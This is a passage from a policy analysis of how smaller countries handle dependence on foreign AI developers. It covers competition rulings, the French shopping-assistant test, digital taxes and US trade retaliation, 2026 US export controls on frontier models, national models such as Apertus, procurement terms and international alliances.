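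Britain can fit its rules to a particular problem, but this takes more work from officials. The CMA investigated Google's search business for about nine months before designating it in October 2025. In January 2026, about a year after the investigation began, the CMA proposed a draft rule that would let publishers keep their articles out of Google's AI answers without disappearing from ordinary search results. Japan's law resembles part of the European list, which makes it cheaper to follow because Apple and Google have already had to make many of the changes for Europe.

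### The French shopping test

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, opened an inquiry into AI agents in January 2026 and published its opinion six months later. It tested where ChatGPT and Gemini look for products, because if people start to shop through assistants, the firms that run them will influence which shops people find.

Between 20 and 30 May, it asked each assistant 350 questions that a consumer might ask when buying electronics or household appliances, or booking transport or a hotel. For the electronics and appliances, it then asked 200 follow-up questions about prices at French shops. Officials generated the questions with software, checked them by hand and sent them through the connections that developers use, with web search switched on. They recorded which sites each assistant consulted.

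| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Site consulted most, first questions | Reddit (306 of 350) | YouTube (68 of 350) |
| Site consulted most, follow-up questions | Reddit (171 of 200) | Idealo, a price comparison site (174 of 200) |
| Different sites used for 100 transport questions | 42 | 112 |
| Different sites used for 50 hotel questions | 152 | 276 |

The opinion gives a lower share, 49%, for ChatGPT's use of Reddit in follow-up questions, but this appears to be a mistake. The figure divides 171 by 350, the number of first questions, when there were only 200 follow-ups. The share should be about 86%.

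ChatGPT cited Reddit only twice in its answers to the first questions, so a shopper would have had little idea how often it looked there. It often turned French questions into English searches, which led it to more English-language sites. That could put local shops and reviewers at a disadvantage in any non-English-speaking country.

Google owns YouTube, but the test can't show whether Gemini favoured it or used product videos simply because they were useful. The authority warns that the results are not statistically significant and that the assistants may behave differently in their ordinary apps. Gemini's website appears to draw on more of Google's own services, so the test may have missed some favouritism. Since the authority published its questions and code, even a small regulator could repeat the test in its own language.

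### What the authority recommended

AI agents currently send French online shops less than 5% of their visitors, but the Autorité de la concurrence expects that the share could approach 25% by 2030. An assistant that promoted its owner's products, or those of firms that paid it, could then seriously harm other sellers. Shops would also lose information about their customers if people bought things without leaving the assistant. The authority's *AI agents* also reports that companies it consulted worry that agents able to negotiate prices might collude.

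The authority makes six recommendations:

1. Governments should fully apply existing laws before writing new ones, start with guidelines where something new is needed, and make any new law at EU level.
2. Competition authorities should watch investments in rival developers, default assistants and the way agents rank what they recommend.
3. The Commission should consider designating the cloud marketplaces that sell AI models under the DMA.
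4. Public bodies should help users compare assistants and should test the assistants themselves.
5. Companies should let other firms' assistants work with their services, and let users switch without losing much information.
6. Companies should develop the technical standards for shopping agents openly, so that no dominant firm controls them.

The last recommendation already matters in practice. Google and OpenAI have each launched a standard that lets agents deal with shops, and a shop that supports only one may be harder to reach through agents that use the other.

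The opinion is advisory. It accuses no company of breaking the law and does not prejudge a later case. But officials heard from Google and OpenAI before publishing it, and they can use what they learned to start an investigation. An advisory inquiry also gives a foreign government little to retaliate against.

### The first binding rules for assistants

The EU adopted binding rules the day before the French opinion appeared. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes two decisions under the DMA. One gives rival assistants access to Android features that Google's assistant uses. A user will be able to wake a rival assistant by voice and have it book a taxi in another app. About 60% of EU smartphone users have Android phones, and they should start to see the changes in July 2027.

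The other decision requires Google to share anonymised search data from January 2027, for a price set by a formula. AI chatbots that offer web search qualify to receive it. Google may first check whether sharing data with a particular company would create serious security or privacy risks. These proceedings can't lead to a fine by themselves, but the decisions are binding unless a court overturns them.

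Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, finds that the Commission gave Google more control than it had planned in April. Only certified assistants will be able to use five of the most valuable Android features, including the ability to operate other apps. Google will run the certification or approve the body that does. Applicants must show, for example, that they are "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and Google can suspend an assistant that it believes could cause serious harm.

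Some check is justified on safety grounds, because an assistant that can operate a person's banking app could do serious damage if a malicious web page took control of it. But Google has a commercial interest in failing its competitors, and the standard is vague enough that the Commission would struggle to prove a refusal unfair. Wolters Kluwer contrasts this with an earlier decision about Apple, in which the Commission held that a gatekeeper could not choose which companies benefit.

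Competition remedies have therefore affected AI assistants but barely affected the models they run on. The Android and WhatsApp orders do not give competitors a developer's model or change how anyone trains one. The closest a case has come to doing so was in March 2024, when the French competition authority fined Google €250 million, partly for using publishers' articles to train its Bard chatbot without telling them.

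### Digital taxes and payments to publishers

A digital services tax takes a percentage of a large firm's local revenue, whether or not the firm makes a profit there. If a search company earns €100 million from advertisements shown to people in Spain, Spain's 3% tax costs it €3 million. If its profit margin is 30%, that is a tenth of its profit. Governments adopted these taxes because ordinary company tax depends on where a firm reports its profits, which is often a country with lower rates.

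Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025) listed digital services tax rates of 2% in Britain and 7.5% in Turkey. Most of these taxes cover some combination of advertising, online marketplaces, social media and sales of user data. They apply only to very large companies. Crowell & Moring's *USTR Launches 301 Investigations into Digital Services Taxes* put the threshold at £500 million of worldwide revenue in Britain's proposal and €750 million in most of the others. The largest such companies are mainly American, which is why the United States calls the taxes discriminatory.

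Britain's tax raised about £800 million in the 2024–25 financial year, but it gives AI developers no reason to be more careful, since a firm that halves its testing pays the same as before. It may also miss AI developers almost completely, because a subscription to Claude is neither an advertisement nor a marketplace sale. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and a government could tax those more easily.

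A government could spend the revenue from a digital tax on AI safety. Britain's AI Security Institute costs roughly £66 million a year, less than a tenth of what the country's digital tax brings in. But a government could also fund such an institute from another tax, without a trade dispute.

An Australian law from 2021 lets the government designate a platform that fails to reach payment agreements with news publishers. If bargaining then breaks down, each side names a price and an arbitrator picks one. Google and Meta made deals reportedly worth A$200 million to A$250 million a year to avoid designation, but Meta announced in 2024 that it would not renew its deals. In Canada, Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, while Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in August 2023 to avoid paying.

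Similar payments for AI training data could help newspapers survive and would discourage developers from taking articles without permission. But they would not affect whether a model can help someone break into a hospital's computers, and they could favour the leading developers, which can afford licences that a newcomer can't.

### How Canada lost its digital tax

The United States' main tool against digital taxes is Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate foreign practices it considers unfair and respond with tariffs or other restrictions. In January 2021, USTR (2021) found that taxes in Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and Britain discriminated against American companies. It had reached a similar finding about France in 2019. These disputes ended in compromises that let countries keep their taxes while they negotiated an international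 replacement. The replacement never took effect, and in February 2025 the Trump administration told USTR to consider renewing the investigations.

Canada was the first country to give in to a direct threat. The first payments of its 3% digital tax were due on 30 June 2025, covering revenue back to 2022. On 27 June, President Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax. Two days later Canada cancelled the payments and promised to repeal the tax, and the talks resumed.

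The tax was expected to raise about C$7.2 billion over five years, or C$1.4 billion a year. Canada sells the United States more than C$500 billion of goods a year, so a 0.3% tariff on those goods would have taken as much as the tax would have raised. Dropping the tax was therefore an easy decision, but Canada gained little from it. On 1 August the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%, and in October Trump broke off the talks again over a television advertisement.

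India abolished its tax on online advertising in April 2025 while negotiating with Washington. Britain kept its digital tax in the trade deal it announced the following month, which suggests that the United States will sometimes settle for less than it demands.

Recent trade agreements also limit what governments can do later. In August 2025, the EU confirmed that it would not charge large websites for using telecoms networks. In October, Malaysia promised not to impose digital taxes that discriminate against American companies or require American cloud and social media firms to pay into a domestic fund. South Korea promised in November that its digital rules, including those for online platforms, would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. Phrases like "unnecessary barriers" are broad enough for a developer to use against a safety law, although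 AI safety was not the main purpose of these clauses.

### The dispute with the EU in 2026

American pressure then spread from taxes to competition rules. In December 2025, USTR threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that USTR named the French developer Mistral AI as one of them. Europe's best-known model developer could therefore lose some of its American customers if Europe acts against American firms. The Korea Times (2026) reported in April that the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also hoped for "outcomes" on digital rules from South Korea and Australia.

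On 26 June, Trump threatened any country that imposed a digital tax on American companies with an immediate 100% tariff on all its goods. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) quotes him as saying that the tariff would override any existing trade deal. *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026) reports that the threat came a day after the EU ratified its deal with the United States, and that the EU did not back down.

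An immediate tariff of that size would be hard to justify in court. In February, the Supreme Court struck down the broad tariffs Trump imposed under an emergency law. He replaced them with a 10% tariff under another law, which could last only 150 days. Section 301 remains available but requires an investigation first.

In July, a week after the Android and search decisions, the Commission fined Google €890 million for steering users of its search engine and app store towards its own services. The fine was about one day's sales for Google's parent company. Greer responded the same day in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), calling the two earlier decisions "a de facto forced technology transfer" and a serious risk to users' privacy and security. On 24 July, Trump announced a Section 301 investigation of the EU's trade practices, as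 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

The privacy objection has merit, because search histories can reveal illnesses and debts, and anonymised data sometimes identifies people when combined with other records. The Commission's rules on anonymisation and security checks address this risk, though nobody will know how well until companies start using the data. The charge of forced technology transfer is weaker, because Google doesn't have to hand over Gemini or the software that runs its search engine.

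The latest American tariff proposals, made on 25 November, target 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity, not digital rules (USTR, 2026). But a government facing several trade complaints at once can't be sure that dropping a digital rule will spare it from tariffs, as Canada discovered. The EU can tolerate that uncertainty more easily than a country that sells most of its exports to the United States.

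### Remedies that need not speed up the race

Another strong developer would give a small country lower prices and more choice, but models of AI races suggest it would usually make the race more dangerous too. Some competition remedies carry this risk because they add or preserve a competitor at the frontier, for example by blocking a merger between two leading developers or making one share its training methods. Others make it easier to choose among existing models.

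A right to switch belongs to the second kind. Suppose a hospital finds a more reliable assistant that would save it $200,000 a year in mistakes, but moving its records and retraining staff would cost $500,000. The switch would take two and a half years to pay for itself, which is too long if the hospital signs two-year contracts. If the old supplier had to export the hospital's data in a usable form, and this cut the cost to $100,000, the switch would pay for itself in six months. The old supplier would then have more reason to fix its assistant's mistakes. A right to switch helps only with failures that customers notice and care about, and some customers would use it to move to a cheaper, less careful developer.

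Equal access to phones and messaging services also lets existing assistants compete without anyone having to train a more capable model. However, it could still speed up the race. If the Android decision brings OpenAI or Anthropic more European customers, they will have more money to spend on computing power. Google may also develop Gemini faster if it can no longer rely on being the default. These effects are probably small compared with those of the worldwide contest for business customers, but a regulator shouldn't assume they are zero.

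A duty to supply could protect local companies that build on foreign models. When Anthropic cut off Windsurf in 2025, the start-up had other suppliers, but a small country's firms might have fewer. An authority could forbid a dominant developer from dropping customers merely because they compete with it, while still letting it cut off those that misuse its models. In Tsoy's model, rivalry among the businesses that use AI also encourages spending on safety.

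Access rules can include a safety condition, as the Android decision does, so that unsafe assistants don't gain the same privileges as safe ones. The condition would be more credible if an independent tester, instead of Google, judged whether assistants met it. Small countries could share the cost of testing.

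## Public models, procurement and alliances

Fines, bans and competition orders can change how a foreign developer behaves in a country, but they can't make it keep selling there. A government that fears losing access can pay for a public model, write protections into its procurement contracts, or act with other governments.

### Four risks of relying on foreign AI

Overpaying is the mildest risk. Once a tax office has built its software around one model, the supplier can charge more or offer a weaker model for the same money. A credible second supplier usually prevents this.

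An outage is a technical failure or a shortage. A service that works 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. An office that can switch between two such services would be without both for only about 13 minutes a year if they failed independently. The real figure would be higher, because two developers may rent from the same cloud company and fail together. A developer short of chips might also ration its foreign customers first. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI strategy for middle powers (countries with some influence that aren't superpowers), points out that nobody can stockpile AI against such a shortage.

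Loss of access occurs when the supplier or its government deliberately stops a customer from using a model. A second American supplier offers little protection, since one order from Washington could cover both.

The last risk is that a model suits another country's language, laws or politics. It may write poor Estonian, or avoid subjects that are sensitive in China. Adapting an open-weight model often helps with this, but guaranteed access doesn't.

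### When Washington decided who could use a model

The US government intervened several times in 2026, and foreign users were affected differently each time.

| Date in 2026 | What the US government did | What happened to foreign users |
|---|---|---|
| Late April | Opposed Anthropic's plan to extend its Mythos model to 120 companies | Most stayed without it |
| 12 June | Ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lost both models |
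| 26 June | Let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, while OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at its request | Had to wait for both |
| 30 June | Lifted the controls on Anthropic | Regained Fable 5 on 1 July and Mythos 5 slowly |

The Star reported the April objection in *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), and The Business Times reported the partial return in *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

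According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the June order arrived at 5:21 p.m., covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone that day. It believed the government had seen what the company considered a minor way around Fable's safeguards. In Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead blamed the firm's response to the government's concerns. Both sides had a reputation to protect, and outsiders have little evidence for choosing between their accounts.

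Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before its release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request to an American developer. OpenAI first gave the model to about 20 partners, each of which the government had to approve, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied but objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process kept the best tools from "global partners who need them". It released the model widely about two weeks later.

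Ordinary foreign customers lost little. Like Americans, they went without Fable for 19 days but could still use older Claude models. Foreign organisations that wanted Mythos to find flaws in their own software fared worse. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, kept an early version throughout, while the EU's cybersecurity agency was cut off. Seers' *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* reports that big British banks still had no date for access in mid-July. The American bank JPMorgan had been among the first users in April.

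Diplomacy may have helped some countries. Semafor reported that three Japanese banks received Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. It also reported that Anthropic itself had refused EU regulators access, and that OpenAI then offered them its latest model. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the European Commission had GPT-5.5-Cyber by July and was still negotiating for Mythos. So rivalry between the leading developers gave Europe an alternative, at least while Washington allowed it.

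There is a reasonable safety argument for restricting a model that finds software flaws, because attackers could use it too. The main difficulty for foreign governments is that they can't predict the restrictions or take part in deciding them. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that this volatility is itself bad for security. The volatility hasn't ended, either. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its new commitments, which include reporting malicious activity to the government.

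### Four strategies and the limits of self-reliance

The British foreign policy institute Chatham House sets out four strategies in its 2026 paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*.

| Strategy | What the country does | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Becomes hard to replace at one stage of supply | The Netherlands, home of the chip equipment maker ASML | Needs large investment in a niche that may stop mattering |
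| Align | Commits to the United States or China in return for access | United Arab Emirates | Has little room to manoeuvre if the superpower changes its mind |
| Share | Pools money, rules and bargaining with other countries | European Union | Members must agree, and they still rely on American clouds |
| Hedge | Mixes foreign suppliers and keeps a few national capabilities | Japan, Singapore | Costs more to run and may make every supplier suspicious |

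None of the four aims at full independence. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) call control of the whole supply chain "structurally infeasible" for almost any country, because AI depends on minerals, energy, chips, networks, data and skilled people, and a few countries or companies control the supply of several of these. Brookings and its partner, the Centre for European Policy Studies, both receive donations from large American technology firms, which would gain if governments kept buying from abroad. But the conclusion doesn't depend on trusting them, since even the United States relies on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for advanced chips.

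In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Bennett School, Cambridge, 2026), Liu also calls total self-reliance an illusion. Liu prefers small groups of countries whose strengths complement each other, so that no member can easily coerce the rest. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes a much bigger coalition, in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would build AI for robots, hospitals and power grids, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. It estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars, but says existing European and national funds could plausibly provide only tens of billions.

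The June order was a hard test of all four strategies. It covered every foreign national, with no exception for the aligned Emiratis, the specialised Dutch or the EU as a bloc. Hedging worked best, because customers that could already run their work on another model lost only some quality. An order covering several American developers for a year would be much harder to withstand, and only a model on the country's own computers would be enough.

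### The case for and against spending public money

Supporters can present a national model as a form of insurance. Suppose a three-month cut-off would cost a country's public services $200 million, and there is a 5% chance of one each year. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If an existing open-weight model on local computers could do 60% of the work, it would save $6 million of that, so keeping it ready for $3 million a year would be worthwhile. A newly built national model that could do 70% of the work would save only another $1 million a year, far less than it would cost.

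The insurance argument is therefore a stronger reason to have a fallback than to train a new model. The case for training is stronger if a cut-off could last for years, or if developers stopped releasing free open-weight models. Training a model also produces people who understand how models work, whom governments need to assess foreign developers' claims. A public model can serve languages that commercial developers neglect, and researchers can study it without asking a company's permission.

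The first argument against public models is that public projects are much smaller than private ones. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. The EU's plan for up to seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI, is worth about €30 billion over several years if private investors contribute their share, or roughly 5% of that one-year total. According to Brookings, the public contribution has shrunk from an ambition of €20 billion in February 2025 to at most €10 billion in July 2026.

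Leicht also objects on political grounds that a national model that falls behind fails slowly, and ministers who have paid for it wait for the next version instead of negotiating for better foreign models. They may also force schools and hospitals to use it. Leicht has argued for the exporter's side of such deals too, in a report he co-wrote on how the United States could export more AI to its allies, but the danger he describes is familiar from other industrial projects. He accepts a modest national developer as a fallback as long as the government doesn't protect it from competition.

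A public model well behind those of the leading developers is unlikely to speed up the race between them, but it also can't do much to make them more careful, which race theorists hope a cautious public project would do.

### Switzerland's Apertus

Apertus is a good example of what a small country can build. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, and released it in September 2025. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists contributors from ten institutions, including a law firm.

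The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens of text. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The training run on the Swiss supercomputer used about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ threshold in South Korea's AI law. If each chip performs roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run needed about 6 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, it would have cost about $12 million, or a fortieth of the compute bill that Korinek and Vipra's figures imply for Google's first Gemini model. This estimate leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of building the supercomputer.

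Apertus is more open than most open-weight models. Its training data, code and development process can be inspected as well as its parameters, and its licence allows commercial use (CSCS, 2026). A hospital can run Apertus on its own machines, where no foreign government can switch it off. But Apertus was trained on chips from Nvidia, an American company, and its successors will probably need American chips too.

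Apertus performs well below the leading models. In Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Sara Ibrahim writes that some early users called it "unusable". Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can work with images and sound and follows instructions better. Ibrahim finds that it has narrowed the gap but is still weak at key tasks. One of its developers says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

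People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, but a download doesn't show continued use. The project's community manager knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions, which are better evidence. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes one of them. A local company adapted the smaller version, with 8 billion parameters, to translate documents for the Italian-speaking canton. Translation is a sensible choice because the task is narrow, the documents may be confidential and the work doesn't require advanced reasoning.

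### South Korea's competition for a national model

South Korea has set a higher target. In 2025 its science ministry chose five teams of companies to build national models, aiming for 95% of the performance of the world's best. It planned to spend about 530 billion won (roughly $390 million) and to eliminate teams along the way. The largest early entry, from SK Telecom, has 519 billion parameters but uses only a small part of them for each word. The teams have published their models' parameters but have generally been less open about their training data than the Swiss.

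The ministry running the contest also had to decide what counts as a national model. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, the country's biggest internet company, partly because Naver's entry used a component from Alibaba's Qwen model. That component would have kept working regardless of what Alibaba or Beijing did later, so excluding it did little for security of supply, but it did more for the other aim of teaching Korean firms to build every part themselves.

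Brookings cites the ministry's own figures for the results. The research group Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models. In 2025 it added eight from South Korea, 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Brookings considers this striking given the amount spent, but writes that Korean models are not as good as the best. The list also measures technical interest, not how many customers a model has. South Korea was still ChatGPT's second-largest market for subscriptions in 2025, so a respectable national model doesn't by itself end dependence on foreign developers.

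Singapore has chosen a cheaper route. Its SEA-LION project adapts other developers' models, including Apertus, to Southeast Asian languages. This addresses the language risk directly and leaves the expensive training to others, but it depends on them continuing to publish good models.

### What a government can put in a contract

A government is also a customer, and a contract can require things that no law yet does.

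| Term | What the buyer gets | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | Access to logs, test results and the supplier's staff | The buyer needs experts who can interpret them |
| Incident notice | A warning by a fixed deadline | The clock starts only when the supplier notices the incident |
| Data location | Storage and processing inside the country | American law can still reach data that an American company holds |
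| Switching | Its data back in a usable form, and help with the move | Another supplier must be available |
| Guaranteed access | Reserved capacity and notice before withdrawal | The supplier's government can override it |

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes one set of switching terms compulsory in cloud contracts. These would normally cover a model that an agency rents through a cloud company. Suppose a Danish agency decides on 1 February 2027 to leave its supplier:

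1. The contract can require at most two months' notice, so the move starts by 1 April.
2. The supplier then has 30 days to complete the transfer, and must help and keep the service running in the meantime. If it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible, it can take up to seven months.
3. The agency has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data, after which the supplier must erase it.
4. The supplier can't charge for the switch, because the act bans such charges from 12 January 2027.

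The agency can take its documents and settings but not the supplier's trade secrets. If it has paid to adapt a closed model to Danish tax law, it will probably have to leave the adapted model behind and repeat the work. It should therefore keep its own copies of the examples used to adapt the model and the tests the model had to pass.

These terms protect well against high prices and poor service. They would have been almost useless on 12 June, when Anthropic shut off its models within hours. An orderly switch takes up to three months, and a contract can't oblige an American company to break American law. A buyer that fears a cut-off has to arrange protection beforehand. It could pay a second supplier to stand by, as Chatham House recommends, or keep a tested open-weight model on local machines.

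Contracts need separate terms for audits and incident reports. The EU's model clauses for public bodies that buy high-risk AI systems cover record-keeping, human oversight and audits, but leave liability to the main contract. A regulator can also impose similar duties on behalf of a whole industry. In July 2026 Britain named four American cloud companies as critical providers to its financial sector, which brings them under financial regulators' supervision. Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds Banking Group, who advises the finance ministry, proposed in Seers' article that AI developers be named as critical providers too.

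A government could use its contracts to improve safety as well as supply, for example by buying only models that an independent body has tested for dangerous abilities. Developers would weigh the effort of complying against the value of the contracts, as they would with a small country's strict law, so the government would do better to agree on one test with other governments.

### Energy, sites and chip-making inputs

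A country that has something developers need can ask for more than a contract would normally give it. Chatham House thinks energy may be the strongest of these assets, because electricity could be the main limit on AI by 2030. Cheap power and cool weather make Canada and the Nordic countries attractive for data centres.

The clearest deal so far is Stargate UAE, a data centre in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and other American companies announced with the Emirati firm G42 in May 2025. It is planned to use one gigawatt of power, on a campus with room for five gigawatts. The Emirates offered land, energy and capital, and promised to finance equally large data centres in the United States. In return they wanted Nvidia's best chips, which they couldn't import without American licences. Early reports described imports of up to 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. By November 2025, the US government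 had approved up to 35,000 for G42.

The Emirates therefore obtained real concessions, though slowly and on a smaller scale than the first reports suggested. They didn't get a say in who may use new models. After the June order, an Emirati minister, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that strategic partners should be "included in the process" rather than have the controls imposed on them. A data centre on Emirati soil also doesn't give the Emirates the models that run in it. They could cut off its electricity, but they would lose the service and probably the next investment.

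Leicht proposes a direct bargain he calls "compute for access". A host country would provide sites and power, and in return the developer would guarantee the country's government and businesses a share of the computing capacity and access to the models. He thinks the technology agreement between Britain and the United States came closest to this, but it has stalled.

Chip-making inputs are harder to replace than land. ASML is the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could in theory stop other countries from expanding their chip production. But American export rules already cover some foreign equipment that contains American technology, and a Dutch embargo would hurt ASML first. As a warning, Liu cites Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own suppliers. Such an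 asset is probably most useful as an unspoken reason for others to behave well. Brookings likewise advises against using these inputs to pressure other countries.

### What joint action has delivered

Joint testing has produced more than most other forms of cooperation. Ten members, including Australia, Kenya, Singapore, the EU and the United States, formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In an early exercise, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, Malay and Telugu, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. A country would have struggled to learn this from a developer's own English-language tests. A later exercise covered AI agents.

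The network mostly tests models that are already public, since developers choose which institutes see new ones. Britain's institute has the best access of any outside the United States, and it helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but British banks still had to wait for Mythos like everyone else. Smaller members would gain more if the institutes with early access could share their findings before release, but developers and security agencies have reasons to refuse.

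European countries have also bought computing power together. The EU and Germany shared the cost of Jupiter, a supercomputer with about 24,000 Nvidia chips that opened in September 2025. Universities and start-ups can apply to use it. It has about a ninth as many chips as Anthropic rents from SpaceX alone. The gigafactories are meant to be far larger, but the Commission did not open the tender for them until 30 July 2026.

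Canada and Germany announced a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026 and signed a declaration of intent on AI, covering areas such as computing power, research and skills. The declaration does not oblige either country to spend anything. A better measure of the alliance would be whether, for example, German ministries buy models from the Canadian developer Cohere or researchers in each country get time on the other's computers.

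The US government may not welcome such groups. It leads its own alliance, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure and includes the EU, Japan and South Korea. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, according to which members can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. The immediate target was a rival organisation led by China, and nobody outside the department knows whether it sent the letter. But the wording could also cover a joint purchasing group of American allies, and governments that depend on American chips would have to take that risk seriously.
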